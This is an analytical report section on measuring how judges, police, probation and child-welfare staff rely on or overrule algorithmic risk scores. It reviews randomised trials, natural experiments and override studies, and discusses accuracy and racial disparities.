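An average of 24 points can also arise in very different ways. Every officer might switch in about half of the disagreements, or half of the officers might switch in all 44 and the rest in only four. In the second case, a suspect's rating depends heavily on who is on duty.

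### Asking the same person twice

In the simplest design, people give a rating, see the score and can then revise their rating. This reveals every change, including partial changes and moves away from the score. In the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, participants changed 7 per cent of their predictions of reoffending after seeing the algorithm's advice.

That figure may understate how persuasive the advice was, because people who already agreed with the algorithm had no reason to change their decisions. If participants had initially disagreed with it in 44 per cent of cases, and every change was towards its advice, they would have adopted that advice in about 16 per cent of the disagreements.

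People may also stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, which would make reliance on the score look lower than it is in normal work. Others may change their answer simply because they have looked at the case again. A control group that answers twice without seeing a score would show how often this happens.

### Showing the score in some cases and hiding it in others

Random assignment avoids both problems because each person makes only one decision per case. If chance alone determines which cases come with a score, any systematic difference between the two groups must be due to the score.

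Researchers ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor pretrial tool, in 1,891 cases. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether the judge's file included the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

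The judge's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that a signature bond requires no deposit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Most of this agreement would probably have occurred without the PSA, since providing it had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

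Judges may have relied on the PSA even though the trial found little overall effect. If the score led them to impose cash bail on ten more people and to release ten others without it, the total would stay the same even though 20 decisions had changed. The trial could also have missed a small effect. With two groups of about equal size and an outcome that occurs in 30 per cent of cases, its margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

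Studies without random assignment have tended to find larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 such studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a risk tool. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a tool is often trying to jail fewer people in other ways, and researchers who simply compare results before and after adoption attribute all of the change to the tool.

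Random assignment can understate a score's influence when the same judge decides cases with and without the score. After seeing many scores, the judge may learn what the tool tends to recommend and follow that pattern when the score is hidden. In the invented example, if this raised agreement in the hidden cases from 56 to 68 per cent, measured reliance would fall from 24 points to 12, even though the tool had become more influential. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges, based on the Dane County data, to examine how a trial's design can shift the estimated effect. Assigning each judge or office to a single condition would reduce the problem but require many more judges or offices.

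A trial in four Utah counties randomised by defendant. Anyone arrested again stayed in the same group, so judges would not see a score that was supposed to be hidden. The Utah judges also made their first decision from electronic files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) points out that researchers could therefore see everything the judge saw, including the results of any criminal history search. In Dane County, something a lawyer said at the hearing might explain why a judge departed from the PSA, but in Utah the explanation should be in the file unless it is something about the judge.

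### Two models for the same applicant

Hiding the score shows what difference having one makes, but not whether a person would have fared better with a different score. Deliberately giving some people a worse score than they deserve would be unethical, but two equally good models often score the same person differently, so researchers can randomise which model's score the decision-maker sees.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score changes decisions, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission from earlier decisions, and staff saw one prediction as a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and kinds of information, but one learned from one year of admissions and the other from two. Staff did not know which model had produced the score.

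The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. The scores differed least at the two ends of the scale and most in the middle. Middling scores were therefore the least dependable, since slightly different training data would often have changed them.

Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to be admitted, whichever model the staff saw. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores affected decisions. But the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions, so admission rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it. The random assignment is a better test of whether the scores changed decisions. When the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher if staff saw the higher score instead of the lower one, a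 difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But a one-point effect would still be large at such a selective university. It admitted only about 4 per cent of the applicants whose lower score was shown, so an extra point would have raised their chances by a quarter.

If staff followed the score, the effect should grow with the gap between the two models.

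**Admission rates by size of the disagreement**

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Lower score shown | Higher score shown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 |

These figures combine the admission rates that Lee and colleagues publish separately for each direction of disagreement. Their breakdown has the wrong sign on the differences where the first model gave the higher score, which makes the results look more erratic than they are. Even after correction, the effect does not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widens. The large negative figure for a gap of five is based on only about a dozen admissions.

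When the two models' scores differed by two or more points, 4.2 per cent of applicants got in if staff saw the higher score and 3.1 per cent if they saw the lower one. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but such results are easy to find by choosing a cut-off after seeing the data. Among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model, Lee and colleagues found no benefit from showing the higher score. The experiment is good evidence that staff did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no influence.

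The study also does not show why the influence was small. Staff may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but ignored differences of a point or two. The university presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. A police force that attaches compulsory measures to each risk level might get a very different result.

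### When a fault displays the wrong score

An accident sometimes allows a comparison that would be unethical to set up on purpose. Since August 2016, staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to "screen in" a call (send it for investigation). A technical fault made some of the score's inputs wrong, often because the database returned a zero for a family that did have a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with corrected ones. Its data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch.

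The tool labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen one out instead of investigating it. Staff still investigated only 66 per cent of all calls with this label, and only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake.

Staff also noticed when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They could see the family's records and had heard the caller, so they could spot a problem without knowing about the fault.

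Those comparisons hold the displayed score fixed, so they show how much staff used other information. Measuring reliance on the score requires holding the real risk fixed and varying the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for calls whose corrected score should have made screening in mandatory. Staff screened in about the same share of these calls whatever score they saw, even when it was far too low, which suggests that the displayed score hardly affected their decisions.

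Yet staff screened in 71 per cent of such calls after the tool was launched, up from 58 per cent before, while the share for all calls stayed at around 45 per cent. The tool may have changed what staff looked for, which would reconcile the two findings. After months of seeing which families scored high, they may have given more weight to the same facts in the records, and so been able to recognise a dangerous case even when the score was wrong.

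The fault did not affect calls at random, however. More information could be missing for a family with a long history than for a family with none, so calls with scores that were too low probably differed from other calls in ways staff could see. The corrected scores also used records as they stood later, by which time the county might have identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to that change, the corrected score partly reflects the decision it is supposed to help explain. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such updates mattered less than the false zeros.

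People's mistakes in calculating a score can also show whether the score changes decisions. A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl used errors in calculating the sentences that Maryland's guidelines recommended. Judges' sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations, but for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high.

### Kentucky's new advice from an old score

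A natural experiment uses a change outside the researchers' control that affects some cases and not others. In 2017, for example, ICE removed release recommendations, and releases then fell by about half. Another natural experiment, in Kentucky, separates the effect of a score from the effect of advice based on it.

Kentucky judges usually set bail in a short phone call, in which a court officer tells them whether the defendant is at low, moderate or high risk. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

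Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so Albright could use them to estimate what would have happened to the other defendants without one. For example, if release without money bail had risen by 17 percentage points for the other defendants and by 3 for the high-risk group, the recommendation would account for 14 points. Albright estimated that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or roughly half.

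Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The scale ran from 0 to 24, and a defendant with 13 points received the recommendation while one with 14 did not. Such defendants are nearly alike, but judges already treated "moderate" and "high" differently before the law. She therefore subtracted the gap in treatment before the law from the gap after it, and the effect was again about 50 per cent.

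Judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame, because a judge can point to the legislature's advice if someone released on that advice commits a crime. Her results fit this explanation, but judges may also have felt obliged to respect what the legislature wanted. The comparison period before the law was also short, at less than three months.

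Even with the recommendation, judges released only about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. This low agreement rate does not mean that the advice failed. In Dane County, judges agreed with the tool much more often, but it hardly affected their decisions.

### Use that fades and varies

Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, and the change in bail decisions did not last. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that judges changed their decisions significantly at first but gradually returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016.

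A trial that ends after six months could therefore find strong reliance on a tool that staff will largely ignore three years later. It could also understate later reliance if staff are slow to trust the tool. In Kentucky, the version that Albright studied was in use only until mid-2013, so some of the decline may reflect the change of tool rather than judges' habits.

Judges in Kentucky also differed in how they responded to the recommendation. Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, since those who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. It therefore widened a racial gap, although it did not depend on race.

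Virginia has used a risk tool for sentencing statewide since 2002, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Virginia and Kentucky as case studies and argued that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Their later research on Virginia, summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that the tool led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter sentences for people with low scores. Judges used the scores less over time.

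Virginia's judges also departed from the tool in consistent ways. Young defendants tended to have high scores, but judges were lenient with them. The judges may have accepted the forecast and still thought young defendants were less to blame. They also gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score, and differences in blame are a much less convincing explanation for that.

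### What staff do with a score

Interviews can help explain statistical patterns. Pennsylvania courts had to start consulting a new risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges there. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the risk score. Instead, the tool printed "Additional Information" on a form when it rated someone as low or high risk, to suggest that the judge order a background report. Some judges did not know where on the form to look. One could not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

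Most of the judges had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered one in every case that went to trial, and others almost never did. A judge who always orders a report will agree with 100 per cent of the suggestions to order one, even if he reads none of them and so doesn't rely on them at all.

Few of the judges objected to statistics in general, and several supported other risk tools. They ignored this one mainly because it did not help with a decision they found difficult. Pruss approached 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than most, so judges overall may have used the tool even less than her interviews suggest.

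In *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022), English police officers describe using scores more actively. Their force ranks suspects and offenders by risk of reoffending and the harm their past crimes caused. Officers filter the list by area or type of offence, check the files of people they do not recognise, and weigh the score against other priorities, such as complaints about disorder in the town centre. A chief inspector described a woman whose score had risen because police had arrested her with more than 20 others in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, and officers took her off the force's list of priorities after reading her file.

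The names at the top of the list were often people the officers already knew. In those cases the score confirmed a decision they would probably have made anyway, much as Urwin had expected in Durham, but officers could still use it afterwards to justify that decision. The chief inspector also worried that officers might overlook a high score, somebody would get hurt, and people would ask why the police did nothing. Officers who share this worry have a reason to look at the score and record that they did, whether or not it affects what they do next.

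Marciniak interviewed only seven people, all keen users suggested by the manager responsible for introducing the system. Their accounts show what officers can do with a score, but not how common each use is.

Staff can also influence the score. Marciniak cites two studies of offender management, by Robinson (2003) and by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues (2009), in which staff used their discretion over what to enter so that the score matched their own judgement. The file would then show a decision that agreed with an earlier score, although staff had made the decision first. The same could happen with VioGén.

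### Records that separate influence from agreement

An agency that stores only the score and the final decision cannot tell a judge who never reads the form from an officer who follows the score blindly. It also needs to record the person's judgement before they see the score. In the first two cases in the table below, the final rating matches the score, but the officer changed his mind only in the second.

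| Rating before the score | Score | Final rating | What the officer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Agreed from the start |
| Moderate | High | High | Switched to the score |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Kept his own view |
| Low | High | Moderate | Moved part of the way |
| High | High | Moderate | Moved away from the score |

The computer has to lock the first rating before it displays the score, or officers can look at the score and then fill in both ratings. It should save the score as the officer saw it, along with the answers used to calculate it and the version of the tool. In Allegheny County, no one could have discovered from the corrected scores alone that staff had been looking at wrong ones. If officers can redo a form, the computer needs to keep every attempt. Recording who made each decision would show whether a few people account for most of the changes.

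Anyone who changes a rating or rejects the score should also give a reason. Inspectors found most of the explanations they checked at ICE insufficient, so a short list of options might produce better answers than an empty box. The options could be that the officer knew a fact the tool did not use, thought an entry in the record was wrong, was applying a local policy, or accepted the forecast but wanted a different response. An officer who chooses either of the first two should have to name the fact or entry so that somebody can check it.

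The last item is the outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Without it, the agency can measure how often the score changed decisions but not whether the changes were improvements. Outcomes are harder to interpret when the decision affects them, since someone in detention cannot miss a court date.

Asking for a first rating in every case takes time and may make officers less willing to change their minds. An agency could instead ask for one in a random tenth of cases and show the score immediately in the rest. The first ratings would give the agreement rate with the score hidden, and the other cases would give the rate with it shown. Officers would still see the score before every final decision. With 5,000 cases a year and the invented example's agreement rates of 56 and 80 per cent, the agency could estimate its staff's reliance on the score to within about five percentage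 points.

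## Whether people are right when they overrule a score

In most studies that have tested this, people who overrule a risk score make its forecasts worse on average. A minority do better than the score, apparently because they make good use of facts the tool lacks.

### Facts missing from the model

The best reason to overrule a score is a relevant fact that the tool does not use, which economists call private information. In one case from Urwin's study, 454 of HART's 509 trees rated a suspect low risk based on the 2013 records. Police later arrested the suspect for rape, although they took no further action. National police databases held intelligence, extra criminal history and a warning marker about this person that HART did not have.

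An officer who checked the national databases would have had good reason to doubt the low forecast. But the databases held similar information about people whose risk HART had overestimated. Urwin examined nine suspects in three groups of three, choosing two in each group at random and the third because the case seemed illustrative.

| HART's forecast and what followed | Custody events in 2013 | Suspects with extra national information |
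|---|---|---|
| Low, then a serious offence | 108 | 2 of 3 |
| High, then no new offence | 332 | 2 of 3 |
| High, then a serious offence | 931 | 3 of 3 |

Nine cases are too few to show that the extra information would have improved the forecasts. None of them involved a moderate forecast, although about 726 of the serious offenders HART underrated had one, nearly seven times as many as had a low forecast.

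An officer needs much stronger evidence to justify raising a low forecast to high than to justify raising a moderate one. In 2013, 2.4 per cent of suspects with a low forecast went on to commit a serious offence, compared with 9.6 per cent of those with a moderate forecast and 33.8 per cent of those with a high one. Suppose an officer finds a warning marker for someone with a low forecast. For that person to be as likely to commit a serious offence as the average suspect with a high forecast, the marker would have to be about 21 times as common among low-forecast suspects who commit a serious offence as among those who do not. For someone with a moderate forecast, the equivalent ratio is about five.

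### Inconsistency and irrelevant cues

The case against overriding a score is that people apply their own rules inconsistently and react to things that don't matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges deciding bail released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, whom they tended to release if the current charge was minor. They also tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious.

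Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions. In their simulation, following this model reduced crime more than following the judges themselves. The model had learned the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, but not their variation from case to case, so that variation evidently did more harm than good.

People can lose accuracy by overruling an algorithm even when they have the same facts. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm. Participants in such experiments have no information that the algorithm lacks, so they could only depart from its advice by using the same facts differently.

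Outside pressure can also affect how often people override a score, even when it has no bearing on whether a particular defendant will come to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

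### Outcomes that nobody can observe

If a judge detains someone the tool recommended for release, nobody finds out what that person would have done if freed. This missing-outcome problem makes it hard to check whether overrides are right.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a tool recommends releasing 80 of the same 100. Both lists include the same 68 people, and each has 12 who are not on the other. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 13 miss court or commit a new offence, 10 from the shared 68 and 3 from the judge's other 12. The tool's 80 include the same 10, plus however many of the 12 people the judge detained would have done the same if released. That number is unknown, so the tool's total could be anywhere from 10, which is better than the judge's 13, to 22, which is much worse.

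One solution is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption in their research on Virginia. But it holds only if judges have no useful information beyond the score, and a study of overrides has to test whether they do.

A better solution uses differences between judges. If a court assigns cases by shift, without regard to the defendant, each judge sees a similar mix of people. Researchers can then use the cases of a judge who releases nearly everyone to see how people behave after release, including those a stricter judge would have detained. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

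### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The strongest evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for those rated 6. Defendants stayed in jail in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release, and went free in 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

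The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the study compares the results with those expected from releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. This separates skill from strictness. A judge who detained more people than the algorithm recommended, but ranked defendants in the same order, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate.

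Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. They also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

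The comparison with random release is much less certain, and the true share could be anywhere from about 41 to 97 per cent. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. These numbers imply that only about 9 per cent of the people jailed would have missed court or been arrested again if released, so the judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. But if the estimate of 14.7 per cent were one percentage point too low, which is well within its margin of error, the rate among those jailed would be about 15 per cent, close to the rate among those released.

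The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. For defendants with low scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the researchers had less to extrapolate. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91 per cent, so the judges did not seem to be sacrificing overall accuracy to prevent the worst crimes.

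The remaining 10 per cent or so of judges beat the algorithm, though given the margin of error, the true share could be close to zero. The differences between judges were not just luck. If a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases averaged 0.69 points above it.

Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into a stronger and a weaker group to see what the better ones did differently. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They differed in how they used information outside the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose file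 listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although those facts did predict misconduct.

After the weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate did not change noticeably.

A model that copied how the weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs did only 0.7 points worse than the algorithm, while the judges themselves did 3.5 points worse. Most of the judges' shortfall therefore came from decisions that broke their usual pattern, as in Kleinberg's study. The stronger judges did better than a model that copied them, so breaking their usual pattern generally helped.

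Private information may not fully explain the stronger judges' success. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If these measures prevented some misconduct, a judge could beat the algorithm without being any better at predicting who was dangerous.

Some of the overrides may also have been accidental. The study counts defendants who could not pay their bail as detained, so a judge who set bail too high because he overestimated what the defendant could afford would have overridden a release recommendation without meaning to. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 points more often than the stronger ones.

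A judge's experience, political party and legal training did not predict which group the judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, so it could be a coincidence. It also does not show that custody officers' overrides are poor, because the bail judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and a custody officer who has dealt with a suspect in person may know more.

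The study gives no reason to think overrides are more reliable in the middle of the scale. The stronger and weaker judges had almost identical release rates at every score, so neither group concentrated its overrides in the middle more than the other did.

### Overrides by probation staff

Most people rated by probation staff are supervised in the community, so researchers can see what happens after both raised and lowered ratings. The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), followed 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Officers rated them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which uses 15 factors to produce a score from 0 to 18 and one of four risk categories. They could then move a person to another category with a supervisor's approval.

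Officers overruled the score for 10.6 per cent of people, nearly always to raise the risk level. The last column gives override rates calculated from the published shares.

| PCRA category | Share of all people | Share of overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.7% | 46.5% | 15.5% |
| Low/moderate | 37.8% | 34.4% | 9.6% |
| Moderate | 22.0% | 19.0% | 9.1% |
| High | 8.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

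The two middle categories contained 60 per cent of the people but only 53 per cent of the overrides. Officers changed ratings most often in the lowest category and could not raise ratings in the highest.

The adjusted categories predicted new arrests less well than the original ones. Officers had moved nearly everyone with an override to a higher category, but 15.0 per cent of people with overrides were arrested within two years, compared with 18.9 per cent of the whole sample. This comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because people with overrides had started with lower scores than average. A fairer comparison comes from an earlier study of 58,524 PCRA assessments, which Cohen and colleagues summarise. In that study, people with overrides reoffended about as often as others in their original category. If the officers' forecasts had been right, they should have reoffended as often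 as people in the category officers had moved them to.

Closer supervision could have prevented some of their offences, which would have made correct overrides look wrong. The officers were also not always making their own forecast, since about 45 per cent of the overrides applied a policy on people convicted of sexual offences, and another 7 per cent applied policies on groups such as people with severe mental illness. An agency may reasonably supervise someone closely because of a small chance of a sexual assault, even if he is less likely than a shoplifter to be arrested for anything. But the higher rating is still a worse forecast of any new arrest than the score. The overrides that officers made at their own discretion looked no better, since 15.0 per cent of those people were arrested too.

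Studies of the Level of Service instruments, a family of tools widely used in sentencing and probation, mostly find that overrides make predictions less accurate. In a Canadian study by Wormith and colleagues (2012), staff overrode the tool for 35.1 per cent of 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences and 15.1 per cent of 24,245 others. About nine in ten overrides raised the risk level, and the final ratings predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found the same with a version for young people. Staff changed 74 per cent of ratings for those who had committed sexual offences and 41.6 per cent for the rest, always upwards.

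A habit of raising ratings cannot be the only problem. In Guay and Parent's (2018) study of 3,646 people in Canada, staff lowered 144 ratings and raised 93, yet for the people with an override, the final ratings still distinguished those who reoffended from those who did not less accurately than the original ratings. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which used a different tool, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues, who summarise all four studies, do not report whether the loss of accuracy was larger or smaller in the middle categories.

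### Judges who did better than the tool

Evidence from the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to human judgement. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) departed from its recommendation 30 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant difference between these judges and those without the PSA in either false alarms or missed reoffenders. If the judges who saw it had followed its good advice and rejected the bad, they should have made fewer mistakes than the others.

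The PSA's recommendations produced more errors overall than the decisions of judges who had not seen the PSA, and more false alarms in particular. A judge who always followed the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on too many people who were not going to reoffend.

This result and those from the mid-Atlantic city seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's actual recommendations, including their strictness. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make more mistakes if it recommends cash bail too readily. When a tool's cut point is badly placed, overriding it can improve decisions even if the judge has no private information. Such a court would probably have a high override rate,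 and moving the cut point would be simpler than relying on each judge to correct for it.

The published results for Dane County that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise do not separate middling scores from high and low ones.

### Race and the moderate category

Kentucky's release recommendation helped white defendants more than Black ones. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, an article in Criminal Legal News, describes a 2019 study that found this difference among defendants rated moderate risk. Judges were more likely to reject the recommendation for Black defendants in this group than for white ones, and treated the white defendants as if they were low risk. The study appears to be Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier version of the research on Kentucky's recommendations.

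Part of such a gap could arise even if judges treated similar people alike, because the moderate category was wide. It covered scores from 6 to 13, while the low category covered 0 to 5 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). If Black defendants in the moderate category had higher average scores than white ones, judges who knew their records might have treated them more harshly for that reason. Comparing people with identical scores removes this problem, and Albright still found a racial gap in the 2024 paper, though she attributed it mainly to differences between judges. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one gives less weight to individual judges interpreting the same label in two ways.

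Neither account shows whether the overrides were accurate. Judges may know something about a defendant's risk that the data do not include, and *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* warns that simple comparisons of release rates can mislead for this reason. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of misconduct separately for white and non-white defendants. Among defendants with the same underlying risk, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. The less accurate judges gave race far more importance than the more accurate ones did when asked what they considered in setting money bail.

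Racial differences in overrides do not always disadvantage Black people. Based on the figures in Cohen and colleagues' study, federal probation officers changed the rating of about 16 per cent of white people and 8 per cent of Black people, nearly always to a higher one. The policy on sexual offences accounts for most of this difference. Officers made discretionary overrides for 6.3 per cent of white people and 4.8 per cent of Black people. These rates do not adjust for people's original scores, so they cannot show whether officers treated similar people differently.

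### When an override deserves trust

An override is most likely to be right when it rests on a specific fact that predicts the outcome and is not already in the score. A fact already in the score can predict the outcome well overall but add nothing among people with the same score. For example, suspects with long records reoffend more often than others, but HART already counts past offences, so among suspects with the same forecast, those who reoffend may have hardly longer records than those who don't. An officer who raises a rating because of a long record may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

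An out-of-state address meets the other two conditions, because anyone can check it and the algorithm in the bail study did not use it. But it predicted misconduct poorly, and judges who relied on it made worse decisions. An officer's bad feeling about a suspect might predict something, but nobody else can check it or find out how often such feelings are right.

The strongest reason to override a score is a mistake in the record, such as a zero in place of a family's child-welfare history. Staff who know the real history can then correct the score. A recent, credible threat against a named person is also a good reason if the tool has no information about threats, but how much the threat should raise the rating depends on how often such threats lead to violence.

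Agencies could also give more freedom to people with a good record of overriding, but identifying them takes a lot of data. The judges in the bail study had about 610 cases each on average, but the researchers still could not reliably measure most judges individually. A custody officer with a hundred forecasts would be even harder to assess.

Judging the reasons for overrides would be more practical, because an agency can combine cases from all its officers. It could take everyone with a moderate score and compare reoffending among those with and without a particular warning marker. If people with the marker reoffended clearly more often, officers would have good grounds to override the score because of it, and the agency could consider adding it to the tool.
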